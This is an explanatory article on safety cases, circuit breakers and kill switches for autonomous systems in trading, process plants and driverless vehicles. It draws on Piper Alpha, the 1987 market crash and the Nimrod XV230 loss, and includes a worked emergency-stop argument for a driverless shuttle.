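# Safety cases and tested kill switches for autonomous systems in trading, infrastructure and vehicles

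## What are safety cases, circuit breakers and kill switches?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system when a measured quantity crosses a limit. A kill switch stops a system immediately when a person triggers it. Engineers and regulators rely on all three for autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each action. These systems include trading programs that send orders to an exchange, control systems that run chemical plants and power grids, and vehicles that drive themselves.

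### The basic vocabulary

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The operating domain, which vehicle builders call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. A monitor is a component that checks the running system and reports or acts when a reading crosses a limit. A fallback is what the system does when it can no longer operate normally, and a safe state is a condition in which it can remain without causing the harm in question. A stop function is any means of halting or restricting a system, automatic or not.

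These terms look quite different in a bank, a chemical works and a street:

| | Trading program | Chemical plant | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A fault makes the program buy more than the firm can pay for | A reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it | The car does not detect a pedestrian |
| Operating domain | Certain shares, during exchange hours | A range of temperatures, pressures and raw materials | Mapped streets of one city, in fair weather |
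| Monitor | A running total of orders and losses | A pressure sensor and the logic behind it | Software that compares the cameras with the other sensors |
| Circuit breaker | Orders stop when losses reach a limit | The feed valve closes when pressure reaches a limit | The car brakes when an obstacle comes too close |
| Kill switch | A risk manager cancels all orders | An operator presses the shutdown button | A passenger or remote operator orders a stop |
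| Fallback | The program may only reduce its holdings | The plant runs at low output | The car pulls over |
| Safe state | No waiting orders, and holdings the firm can afford to keep | Reaction stopped, heat and pressure removed | Standing still, clear of traffic |
| Claim in a safety case | "No order leaves the firm after the loss limit" | "The valve closes in time at any permitted temperature" | "The car can reach the kerb after losing a sensor" |

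*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses, inspections and tests, and the reasoning that connects the two. The people writing the case split a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence bears directly on each, and often draw the result as a diagram in a special notation. The argument is usually inductive, meaning that the evidence supports the conclusion but does not prove it. It also holds only for the stated use and surroundings, so good evidence about an autonomous taxi on dry city streets does not show how it behaves in snow.

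### What stopping leaves behind

Switching a system off does not by itself put it in a safe state, and the reason differs from sector to sector.

Stopping a trading program means first cancelling its orders, which are offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. Once someone accepts an order, the firm has a position, meaning that it owns or owes the shares and gains or loses money as the price moves. Cancelling the waiting orders doesn't change the firm's positions. If a faulty program has bought £50 million of shares by mistake, a 4 per cent fall in the price still costs the firm £2 million after the program is switched off. Selling all the shares at once would end the exposure but could drive down the price the firm gets. Stopping a program between two linked trades can be worse. If the program was buying one share and selling a similar one so that the two positions offset each other,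 the firm is left with only one of them and a risk it never meant to take.

Cutting the power to a plant stops the pumps, but hot vessels stay hot and full pipes stay under pressure. Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Little physical evidence survived, so investigators relied on eyewitnesses. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* describes the likely sequence. Workers restarted a pump after maintenance, not knowing that its relief valve was away for service and that only a loosely fitted blank covered the opening. Light hydrocarbons leaked out and caught fire. The explosion broke oil lines on the platform, and the still-pressurized pipelines connecting it to other platforms fed the leaks.

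Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire on Piper Alpha, though their crews could see it. The crews did not feel free to shut down production without an instruction from shore, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. Making Piper Alpha safe therefore meant stopping equipment on other platforms, under other managers.

A car has less stored energy to get rid of, but where it stops can cause problems. When a driverless vehicle cannot continue, its fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such stops going wrong. In 2023, about ten robotaxis halted at once in the travel lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach district and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024,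 several cars pulled over as a safety response and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. That car hit nothing, so a safety measure that counts only collisions would have missed the event. The reports come from journalists, a city agency, a court case and a public hearing, so they show that such stops happen but not how often.

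*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives definitions by Stolte and colleagues that distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state. A vehicle enters a minimal risk condition in response to an event, but the risk may still be too high for a safe state. A "fail-safe" system responds to a fault by giving up its normal function and moving to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A "fail-degraded" system also stays in a safe state but continues to operate at reduced performance. By these definitions, a car that reliably stops in a live lane may not be fail-safe, even though its stop function works.

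Moving to a safe state can itself be dangerous. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets two conditions for a fail-safe manoeuvre: the vehicle must reach its minimal risk condition within a finite time, and it must stay within its safety limits throughout. A walking humanoid robot that loses power to its joints in mid-stride will fall and may hit whatever is next to it. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats stopping as dependent on the robot's state at that moment, because a given emergency behaviour can bring the robot safely to rest only from some postures.

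### Where the ideas came from

Safety cases developed in British industries where an accident could kill many people. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) begins with nuclear power. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 requires a licence for every plant, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. An expert committee developed a strategy of identifying major hazards, controlling them and limiting the damage, and regulations of 1984 then required manufacturers to write a safety report on their own sites. Wagner and Carlan date the start of safety cases to 1989 and credit the same chemical regulations. Wilkinson's earlier dates are more reliable because he worked in offshore safety regulation and follows the rules through their amendments.

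Offshore oil had stayed outside this development until the Piper Alpha disaster. The government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. His report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately (Barrell, 1992). Summarising the findings for Parliament that day, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, said the senior managers of Occidental, the company that ran the platform, "were too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained" (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions, but the inspection system had neglected the way Occidental managed safety.

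Cullen's remedy made the operator responsible for demonstrating safety. The company would have to show "the identification and control of risks to personnel from potential major hazards", in the words of a later debate in Hansard (1991). It would also have to show that its management system was adequate and that people on board had a temporary refuge and a way off. No new installation was to start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The regulations implementing this date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

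Circuit breakers for whole markets, named after the switch that automatically cuts off an electrical current when it gets too high, came out of the crash of 19 October 1987. That day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. President Reagan set up an inquiry under the banker Nicholas Brady, which traced much of the selling to a few large institutions (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). Some of them used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling by rule as prices fall, regardless of whether the price is good. Their sales encouraged other firms to sell before the next round, which lowered prices further and triggered more sales by rule.

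Parts of the market did stop that day, though nobody had planned it. Telephone lines jammed, some dealers did not respond, and the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged. The Task Force called these failures "ad hoc circuit breakers" and showed how the clogged order system made matters worse. Traders called arbitrageurs normally link the stock market to the market in stock index futures, which are contracts on the future level of a share index. When futures are cheap relative to shares, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares. Because they could no longer sell shares quickly, they stopped buying futures. Without those buyers, futures fell further below share prices, and the gap in turn pulled shares down.

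The Task Force concluded from this that halts were inevitable in a violent market and that it was better to design them beforehand and coordinate them across linked markets. A planned pause would let firms settle their debts and check who was still solvent. It would also give buyers time to notice that prices had dropped, and remind large investors that they could not count on selling huge amounts quickly. The Task Force acknowledged that a halt can lock investors into holdings they want to sell. About a decade later, *10 Years After*, a review by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, listed circuit breakers among the reforms that had followed. Exchanges have changed the thresholds since then.

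### Two ways for a stop function to fail

A stop function can fail to act when needed, or it can act when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a false trip.

The fire pumps on the Piper Alpha platform failed to start when they were needed. Fire pumps do not stop a plant, but like a stop function they sit idle until an emergency. The platform's pumps normally started automatically, but Road Safety Education Victoria's *Piper Alpha drilling platform explosion* explains that procedure called for manual mode whenever divers were in the water, as they were during the works under way at the time. The first explosion destroyed the controls, and after that nobody could start the pumps by hand. Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha what have we learned* describes the use of manual mode to protect the divers as a choice of personal safety over process safety. The procedure guarded against an unwanted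 start but left the platform dependent on controls that a fire could destroy.

The 1988 debate about market halts concerned the opposite failure, halting trade too often. A White House working group proposed stopping trade if the Dow fell by 250 points, about half of the fall on 19 October 1987. One person quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* wanted a more sensitive trigger, such as a 15-minute halt after a fall of 100 points, so that halts would become a routine part of the market. Gould (1988) argued against narrow limits in testimony, saying that prices have to be free to move to new levels and that shutting the market often would itself cause disruption.

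Both positions have merit. People know how to handle a stop that happens often, and they find out early if it does not work. However, frequent needless stops cost money, cause harm of their own and give operators a reason to switch the function off. Changing the limit does not solve this problem because, with the same measurements, any limit that catches more real emergencies also produces more false trips.

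### Why each depends on the others

A safety case for an autonomous system nearly always relies on a stop function, because nobody can show in advance that the system will handle every situation. The argument is roughly that if the main controller goes wrong, a monitor detects the fault and a circuit breaker or a person brings the system to a safe state. Writing a safety case can also reveal that a stop function is missing. Wilkinson describes an oil platform from the 1970s whose owners had added a pipeline. While preparing the safety case, they realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and they spent about £6 million fixing this.

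But a safety case can declare equipment safe while the danger goes unaddressed, which Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls "paper safety". Wilkinson reports that regulators regularly found differences between the case and the installation, with some well-run sites submitting poor documents and some poor sites submitting flattering ones. Design analysis can give good reason to think that a stop function should work, but testing is needed to show whether the installed one does work with its present wiring, software and staff.

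A test result is evidence only for the conditions of the test. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which proposes a way to measure fallbacks, therefore does not accept a success rate alone. A claim that a vehicle's fallback works must specify the part of the operating domain, the kind of fault, the traffic scene at that moment, the manoeuvre and the time allowed. For example, 98 successful stops out of 100 on an empty track would be weak evidence that the fallback works at a wet junction at rush hour.

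Conditions also change after testing ends, so Wagner and Carlan attach measurements to the claims and keep taking them once the vehicles are on the road. These later measurements are meant to reveal when a claim supported by evidence collected before approval may be false. If they do, the remedy can include grounding the whole fleet while engineers look for the cause, which requires a working stop function.

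## What does a formal safety case contain?

Before running a driverless shuttle that carries up to twelve people around a business park at no more than 20 km/h, an operator has to explain in writing why doing so is acceptable (the example and its figures are invented). A formal safety case first describes the system and where it will run, then covers what could go wrong and how much risk is tolerable. It then sets out the claims, the support for them, and a plan for keeping both up to date.

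### Describing the system and its hazards

The system description has to state what counts as part of the system. The shuttle's brakes and cameras do. The remote operator's desk, the mobile network that carries a stop command and the contractor who changes the tyres also do if the shuttle isn't safe without them. For this reason, UL 4600, a safety case standard for autonomous vehicles from the American standards body UL, uses the word "item" instead of "vehicle". In the current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the item includes infrastructure, services and support processes that materially affect safety.

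The operating domain comes next. The shuttle's might be one loop of road, on dry or wet asphalt, above 3°C, with slopes of up to 5 per cent. These limits also determine what the evidence has to cover, so including wet asphalt adds a good deal of work on the test track.

Wagner and Carlan divide the hazard analysis into three passes. The first lists the losses that could occur, such as hitting a pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to each. The second assigns the hazards to functions, such as detecting people or braking. The third traces those functions to components and to causes within them, including hardware failures and software defects. Engineers can draw the result as a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and, below it, the combinations of causes that produce it.

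A quantitative fault tree also gives an expected frequency for each cause. Suppose the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss her. If engineers expect the camera to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the scanner one in 500, multiplying the rates gives one in 500,000 for both. That figure is correct only if the misses are independent. Heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once, which would be a common-cause failure. In the worst case, the scanner misses everyone the camera misses, and the true figure is one in 1,000. Wagner and Carlan therefore compare the frequencies in the tree with those the vehicles record on the road.

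The acceptance criterion defines how much risk is tolerable. It can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour, or a comparison, such as being safer than human drivers. British safety law instead requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

Nobody can show with much confidence that autonomous vehicles have a low accident rate until the vehicles have driven a long way. Wagner and Carlan's answer is "positive trust balance", in which a company bases its decision to deploy on the combined strength of its testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and monitoring after launch. This makes the lack of data explicit, but it relies heavily on how well a company is run, which is harder to measure than a braking distance. It could also tempt a company to start with a low standard and promise to fix the bugs in later updates, an excuse that Wagner and Carlan explicitly rule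 out.

### Claims, argument, evidence and assumptions

The top claim combines these decisions. In Wagner and Carlan's template, the claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its domain. "Safe enough" means that it meets the acceptance criterion, and the domain is the one already described.

Sub-claims then break the top claim into parts. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, Beuse and Lieu (2023) explain how their self-driving vehicle company, Aurora, sorts its sub-claims into product claims about the driving system, process claims about how the company develops it, and operational claims about how it runs on public roads. The evidence for product claims changes with the technology, while the evidence for process claims changes less often. Aurora wants each claim to have one named owner, which becomes difficult when several departments have to supply the evidence.

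The argument explains why the sub-claims together are enough to support the claim above them. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion if they were true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "The brakes passed their test, so the shuttle stops in time" is invalid if the test covered only dry roads. It is valid but unsound if the test covered every permitted surface but someone recorded the wrong speeds.

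A safety case states what each piece of evidence is supposed to show. A thousand test reports are not a safety case without those claims, and Beuse and Lieu write that "evidence without a claim is simply trivia". Assumptions are statements that the case relies on without supporting them, such as that the contractor replaces worn tyres. Writing them down lets someone check them later.

The last part is the plan for keeping the case current. Wagner and Carlan want a new version after every safety-relevant change, with software that links each claim to the latest evidence and flags those affected by a change. They attach two kinds of measurements to the claims. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, near hits and traffic violations, measure the remaining risk directly but take time to accumulate. Leading indicators, such as the rate of sensor malfunctions, are available earlier, even in simulation.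 They may predict accidents, but the company has to keep checking that they do.

The plan should also specify how the company will respond when an indicator crosses its limit. Wagner and Carlan list choosing this response among the unsolved difficulties, because the company has to weigh safety against keeping the service running. Agreeing on a response is probably easier before the fleet has been taken out of service.

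### Two notations for the argument

Two notations are common for drawing the argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, defines it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), now in its third version. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the company Adelard, is simpler. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists only three kinds of node.

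| GSN element | Shape | What it does | Shuttle example | CAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | "The brakes grip within 0.5 seconds" | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how the sub-claims support the claim above | "Argue from each quantity in the stopping distance" | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to a piece of evidence | Brake test report | Evidence |
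| Context | Box with rounded ends | Defines terms or limits the scope | Definition of the operating domain | Text inside the claim node |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | States something without support | "Tyres are within their wear limits" | No separate node |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Gives the reason for a claim or an approach | "The formula overstates the distance slightly" | No separate node |

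In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a line with a solid arrowhead runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and a line with a hollow arrowhead runs to its context, assumptions or justification. A hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not developed the support for it. The diagram must not contain loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them, while a justification applies only to its own element. An assumption near the top can therefore affect dozens of test results further down, even though it isn't written next to any of them.

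Anyone who draws two sub-claims under a claim is asserting that if both are true, the claim above is true as well. That is a strong assertion, given that most safety arguments are inductive, and SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true. The diagram does let critics see which steps to question. One of SCSC's examples gives a main protection system the highest grade of required dependability and its backup a lower one, so a reader can reasonably ask why those grades suit the hazards.

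CAE makes the argument node optional, so when a step is obvious the author can link a claim directly to its support. One of Adelard's sample arguments, "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards", would be a justification in GSN. CAE is quicker to learn, but GSN is probably better for a stop function, because stop functions tend to rely on assumptions about maintenance and staffing, and each assumption in GSN has its own symbol.

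### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 requires developers to argue that their product is safe but lets them choose the technology. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a structured set of claims, argument and evidence, along with certain records such as a hazard log. Developers may use any reasonable method to find hazards, and the standard does not mandate an overall design process. It includes long lists of prompts to remind developers of things they may have overlooked. An assessor then judges whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. The 2023 edition describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a developer could meet all of them and still have an unsafe vehicle.

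The standard also assumes that no human supervises the driving. Aurora was testing its vehicles with an operator on board, so Beuse and Lieu's team had to write its own claims about supervised testing.

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different causes of what may be the same accident. If the shuttle hits a pedestrian because an electronic brake controller failed, ISO 26262 applies. It covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and expressly excludes how well those systems perform when they are working normally. If every part worked as built but the software did not recognise a person carrying a large mirror, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise without any fault because the specification or performance falls short. It also covers foreseeable misuse,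 and remote assistance where that can create a hazard.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for more highly automated vehicles and that UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 close the gap. It describes ISO/TS 5083 as covering the design of automated driving systems, checks that a system meets its requirements and is safe in use, and monitoring after launch. A developer could use ISO/TS 5083 to plan the engineering, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to analyse particular hazards, and UL 4600 to check that the results form a complete argument.

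Three of the four standards are under revision:

- UL 4600 is in its third edition, of March 2023, which added trucks to its scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A standards shop still listed that edition as the most recent in June 2026.
- ISO 26262 dates from 2018. Preparations for a third edition began in 2023, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) did not expect a release until some time in 2027.
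- ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and ISO began studying a working draft of the next edition in July 2026.
- ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), which is ISO/TS 5083, came out in April 2025, and ISO marked it for revision that December.

Aurora names no standards in its claims, so it doesn't have to rewrite them when a new edition of a standard comes out. The relevant claim is only that the company continually reviews prevailing standards and documents how it follows them. Readers have to check the evidence to find out which standards Aurora follows.

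### How published cases are arranged

Uber's self-driving unit was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, according to Wagner and Carlan, whose firm reviewed it. Aurora acquired the unit in 2021 and adopted its framework. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five principles organise the claims below it:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal driving, when everything works.
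- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe after a fault, such as a damaged sensor or a burst tyre.
- Continuously improving: the company finds, evaluates and resolves anomalies that could affect safety.
- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Most of the cybersecurity claims belong here.
- Trustworthy: the public can have confidence in the company as well as in its vehicles.

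For each use, Aurora selects the relevant claims from this framework. Its two main safety cases cover driving with an operator on board and driving without one. The driverless case omits the claims about hiring, training and certifying operators. It adds the claim that the vehicle can detect a fault and bring itself to a minimal risk condition, because there is no longer an operator to act as the fallback.

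The robotaxi company Waymo builds its safety case around the absence of unreasonable risk. Wagner and Carlan summarise the approach, which Waymo published in 2023, as three layers: the hardware platform, the driving behaviour, and deployment and operations. Waymo looks for architectural, behavioural and operational hazards, sets acceptance criteria for the risk that remains, and keeps checking its estimates after deployment.

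Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework has three pillars. Under "Live It Right", the organisation argues that it has a sound safety culture and deploys new technology responsibly. Under "Engineer It Right", it argues that the design is safe and that its engineers followed rigorous methods. Under "Operate It Right", it argues that restrictions on use, such as keeping away from school zones, are in force and that causes of hazards occur about as often as predicted in the fault trees. The framework does not yet cover cybersecurity.

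Aurora would classify an emergency stop under "fail-safe". The Open Autonomy framework would cover its design under the second pillar and its record in service under the third. Waymo's layers would probably divide it between the hardware that does the braking and the software that triggers it. Where the emergency stop is classified matters less than whether someone is responsible for the claim. Aurora has published the first four levels of its argument, and Wagner and Carlan have published the first nine of theirs. Outsiders can use these to see how the claims are divided, but they would also need the test results to check whether the evidence supports those claims.

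### A worked fragment: the shuttle's emergency stop

The claim is that the shuttle's emergency stop brings it to rest within the stated distance of 10 metres throughout its operating domain.

The first step is to clarify "within 10 metres", which could mean 10 metres from where the shuttle was when a remote operator pressed the button, or from where it was when the signal arrived. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres every second, so a one-second network delay would use up more than half the distance. A context element therefore states that the distance is measured from where the shuttle receives the signal. The network delay needs a separate claim elsewhere in the case.

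The strategy is to argue from the quantities that determine the distance. The shuttle continues at speed *v* for a time *t* until the brakes grip, and then slows at a steady rate *a*, so the distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The shuttle is travelling at 5.56 metres per second, and the delay before the brakes grip is 0.5 seconds. The brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second on level ground, but by only about 2.5 on a 5 per cent downhill slope. On that slope, the shuttle travels 2.8 metres before the brakes grip and 6.2 metres afterwards, 9 metres in all. The margin is small, since a delay of 0.7 seconds would bring the total to 10.1 metres.

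Each quantity becomes a sub-claim, with one more for faults:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| No slope on the route is steeper than 5 per cent | Survey of the whole loop | A document, as long as the route has not changed |
| The shuttle never exceeds 20 km/h | Design of the speed limiter; speeds logged on the steepest descent with a full load | A document for the design, a test for the result |
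| The brakes grip within 0.5 seconds of the signal | Timings for the passenger button, the remote command and the automatic monitor | A test on the finished vehicle |
| On level ground the brakes slow a full shuttle by at least 3 metres per second every second, on every permitted surface | Measured stops on dry and soaked asphalt, with warm and cold brakes | A test |
| No single fault prevents the brakes from working | Wiring diagrams and failure analysis; trials with each circuit disconnected in turn | A document for the design, a test for the vehicle as built |

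Only the survey is sufficient as a document alone. The brake supplier's data sheet may list a delay of 0.3 seconds, but the delay in the finished shuttle also includes the software that passes on the signal, and the supplier has never seen that software. Complete stops on the steepest wet stretch cross-check the figures in the sub-claims. If the shuttle regularly takes 9.8 metres to stop where the calculation gives 9, one of those figures is probably wrong, even though the stop is still within its limit.

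The fragment's one assumption is that the maintenance contractor keeps the tyres and brake pads within their wear limits. Every braking result depends on this assumption because the engineers tested a shuttle in good condition. An operator that does not want to rely on the assumption can turn it into a sub-claim and support it with inspection records.

Wet leaves from the trees along the route could provide a defeater. They cover a shaded slope every autumn, and the operating domain permits wet asphalt, but the engineers tested only on clean surfaces. If leaves limit braking to 2 metres per second squared, the slope reduces that to 1.5 and the stopping distance grows to about 13 metres. The sub-claim about braking is then false, and so is the top claim, although every test report in the file is accurate. Version 3 of GSN lets engineers draw such a counter-argument in the diagram, where it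 stays visible until someone answers it.

The operator can answer by stating a longer stopping distance, if the shuttle's sensors have enough range. It can also exclude leaf-covered road from the operating domain, but then something has to detect the leaves or someone has to sweep them up, and the safety case needs evidence that the detection or sweeping works. Or it can limit the shuttle to 15 km/h on that slope in autumn, which reduces the calculated distance to about 8 metres. That figure depends on a guess about how slippery the leaves are, so the engineers still have to test the stop on wet leaves.

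## How can one tell whether a safety case is sound?

### A safety case that left the fatal hazard open

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew had their first warnings within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, and that the pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode six minutes later. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

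BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft wrote its safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss at the government's request, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a carefully written safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

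According to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards carried both labels, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, so the two figures overlap. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not say how many hazards were still open. The Ministry's team, which had not read the reports carefully, later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

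The relevant hazard, H73, was already on the list, and anyone who asked why it was still open could have held up the approval. BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had followed its own procedures in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

Haddon-Cave said the Nimrod safety case became a form-filling exercise because people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. The people who flew and maintained it at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with a major role for operators and maintainers, and call them "Risk Cases" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The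 government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more sceptical of the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If the top claim is "the shuttle is safe", the people making the case tend to look for support and treat contrary reports as a nuisance. They would look for different things in the same test data if they were asked how the shuttle could kill someone.

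*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match those of Haddon-Cave, who complained that military safety cases argued that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

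Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore oil is dangerous under any system of regulation and Britain imposed safety cases on it in response to the Piper Alpha disaster. A fair test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases.

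Nobody seems to have done such a test. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reviewed the literature in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* and found almost no serious research into whether safety cases improve safety enough to justify their cost. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. Accounts of large projects that had used safety cases successfully were "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three reviewers work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation began, so they had little reason to play down favourable evidence.

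The lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail, because companies rarely publish them and no manager will pay to put the same system through two rival safety processes so that researchers can compare the results. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to write down competing explanations of how a safety case changes what engineers do, including unflattering ones, and check them against real projects. For example, writing the argument might make engineers understand their system better, or it might take money away from more useful work, such as following a detailed technical standard. These explanations predict differences in how engineers spend their time, which researchers can observe without waiting for an accident.

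### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

The most developed reply to Leveson comes from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires the people writing a safety case to look for defeaters and record each one with its resolution. They can also write a countercase, an argument for the opposite claim. For the driverless shuttle of the previous section, someone would argue that it does *not* stop within 10 metres. That person would have a reason to walk the route in October, when wet leaves could lengthen the stopping distance.

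Most safety arguments are inductive, but Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if everything listed under it is true. This usually requires an extra statement, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls a side claim. For example, to get from "the shuttle stopped in time on every surface we tested" to "it stops in time on every permitted surface", the safety case must also state that the tested surfaces represent all the permitted ones. Stating this doesn't remove the doubt, but it lets someone check the assumption.

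Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) accept that some doubts will remain. Engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that two is enough, but three could still occur. The people writing the safety case then have to estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, and decide openly whether to accept the risk.

In a NASA report (2016), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposals for expressing overall confidence in a safety case as a number and found that the techniques could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby think their method avoids this problem because it calculates probabilities conservatively, and only for arguments that have already passed logical checks. Even so, they attach little significance to the absolute values for higher-level claims, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). If one version of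 a shuttle's safety case scores 0.90 and another 0.95, the second is probably better supported, but neither figure is the probability that the shuttle is safe.

Assurance 2.0 works well for an honest team with a blind spot. It helps less when a team mainly wants quick approval, because that team can list weak objections and refute them. Listing serious problems is not enough either, since such a list already existed in the Nimrod case. A defeater protects people only if someone with authority refuses to approve the system until the defeater is resolved.

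### Checking someone else's case

That points to independent assessment, which QinetiQ was supposed to provide. But an assessor can be formally independent and still not do the work. Haddon-Cave quotes similar complaints from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, years before the Nimrod was lost. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was actually happening, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

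Two papers that the engineering society SAE published in April 2026 describe the work in more detail. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a three-stage method that includes reviews of the argument and the evidence. Assessors trace the argument to safety cases that other experts have already examined, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, then evaluate the quality of the evidence in a separate, structured process. Wagner has used the method on several developers' safety cases while the vehicles were still in development, when gaps are cheaper to fix.

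Comparing a new argument with an established one is a quick way to find missing claims, but it can miss claims that both leave out. The Open Autonomy framework leaves out cybersecurity, for example, so an assessor who relied on it alone could overlook the same gap in a developer's case.

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim on procedural support, meaning that the company has a defined process for the activity, and on implementation support, meaning that the company can show people followed that process. It scores the status of each piece of evidence separately.

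For the shuttle's tyres, a written inspection schedule would count as procedural support, and the mechanics' weekly measurements as implementation support. An assessor who saw only the schedule would learn nothing about the tyres, because it might not have been followed. The Ministry's Nimrod team, for instance, had a Safety Management Plan and did not follow it.

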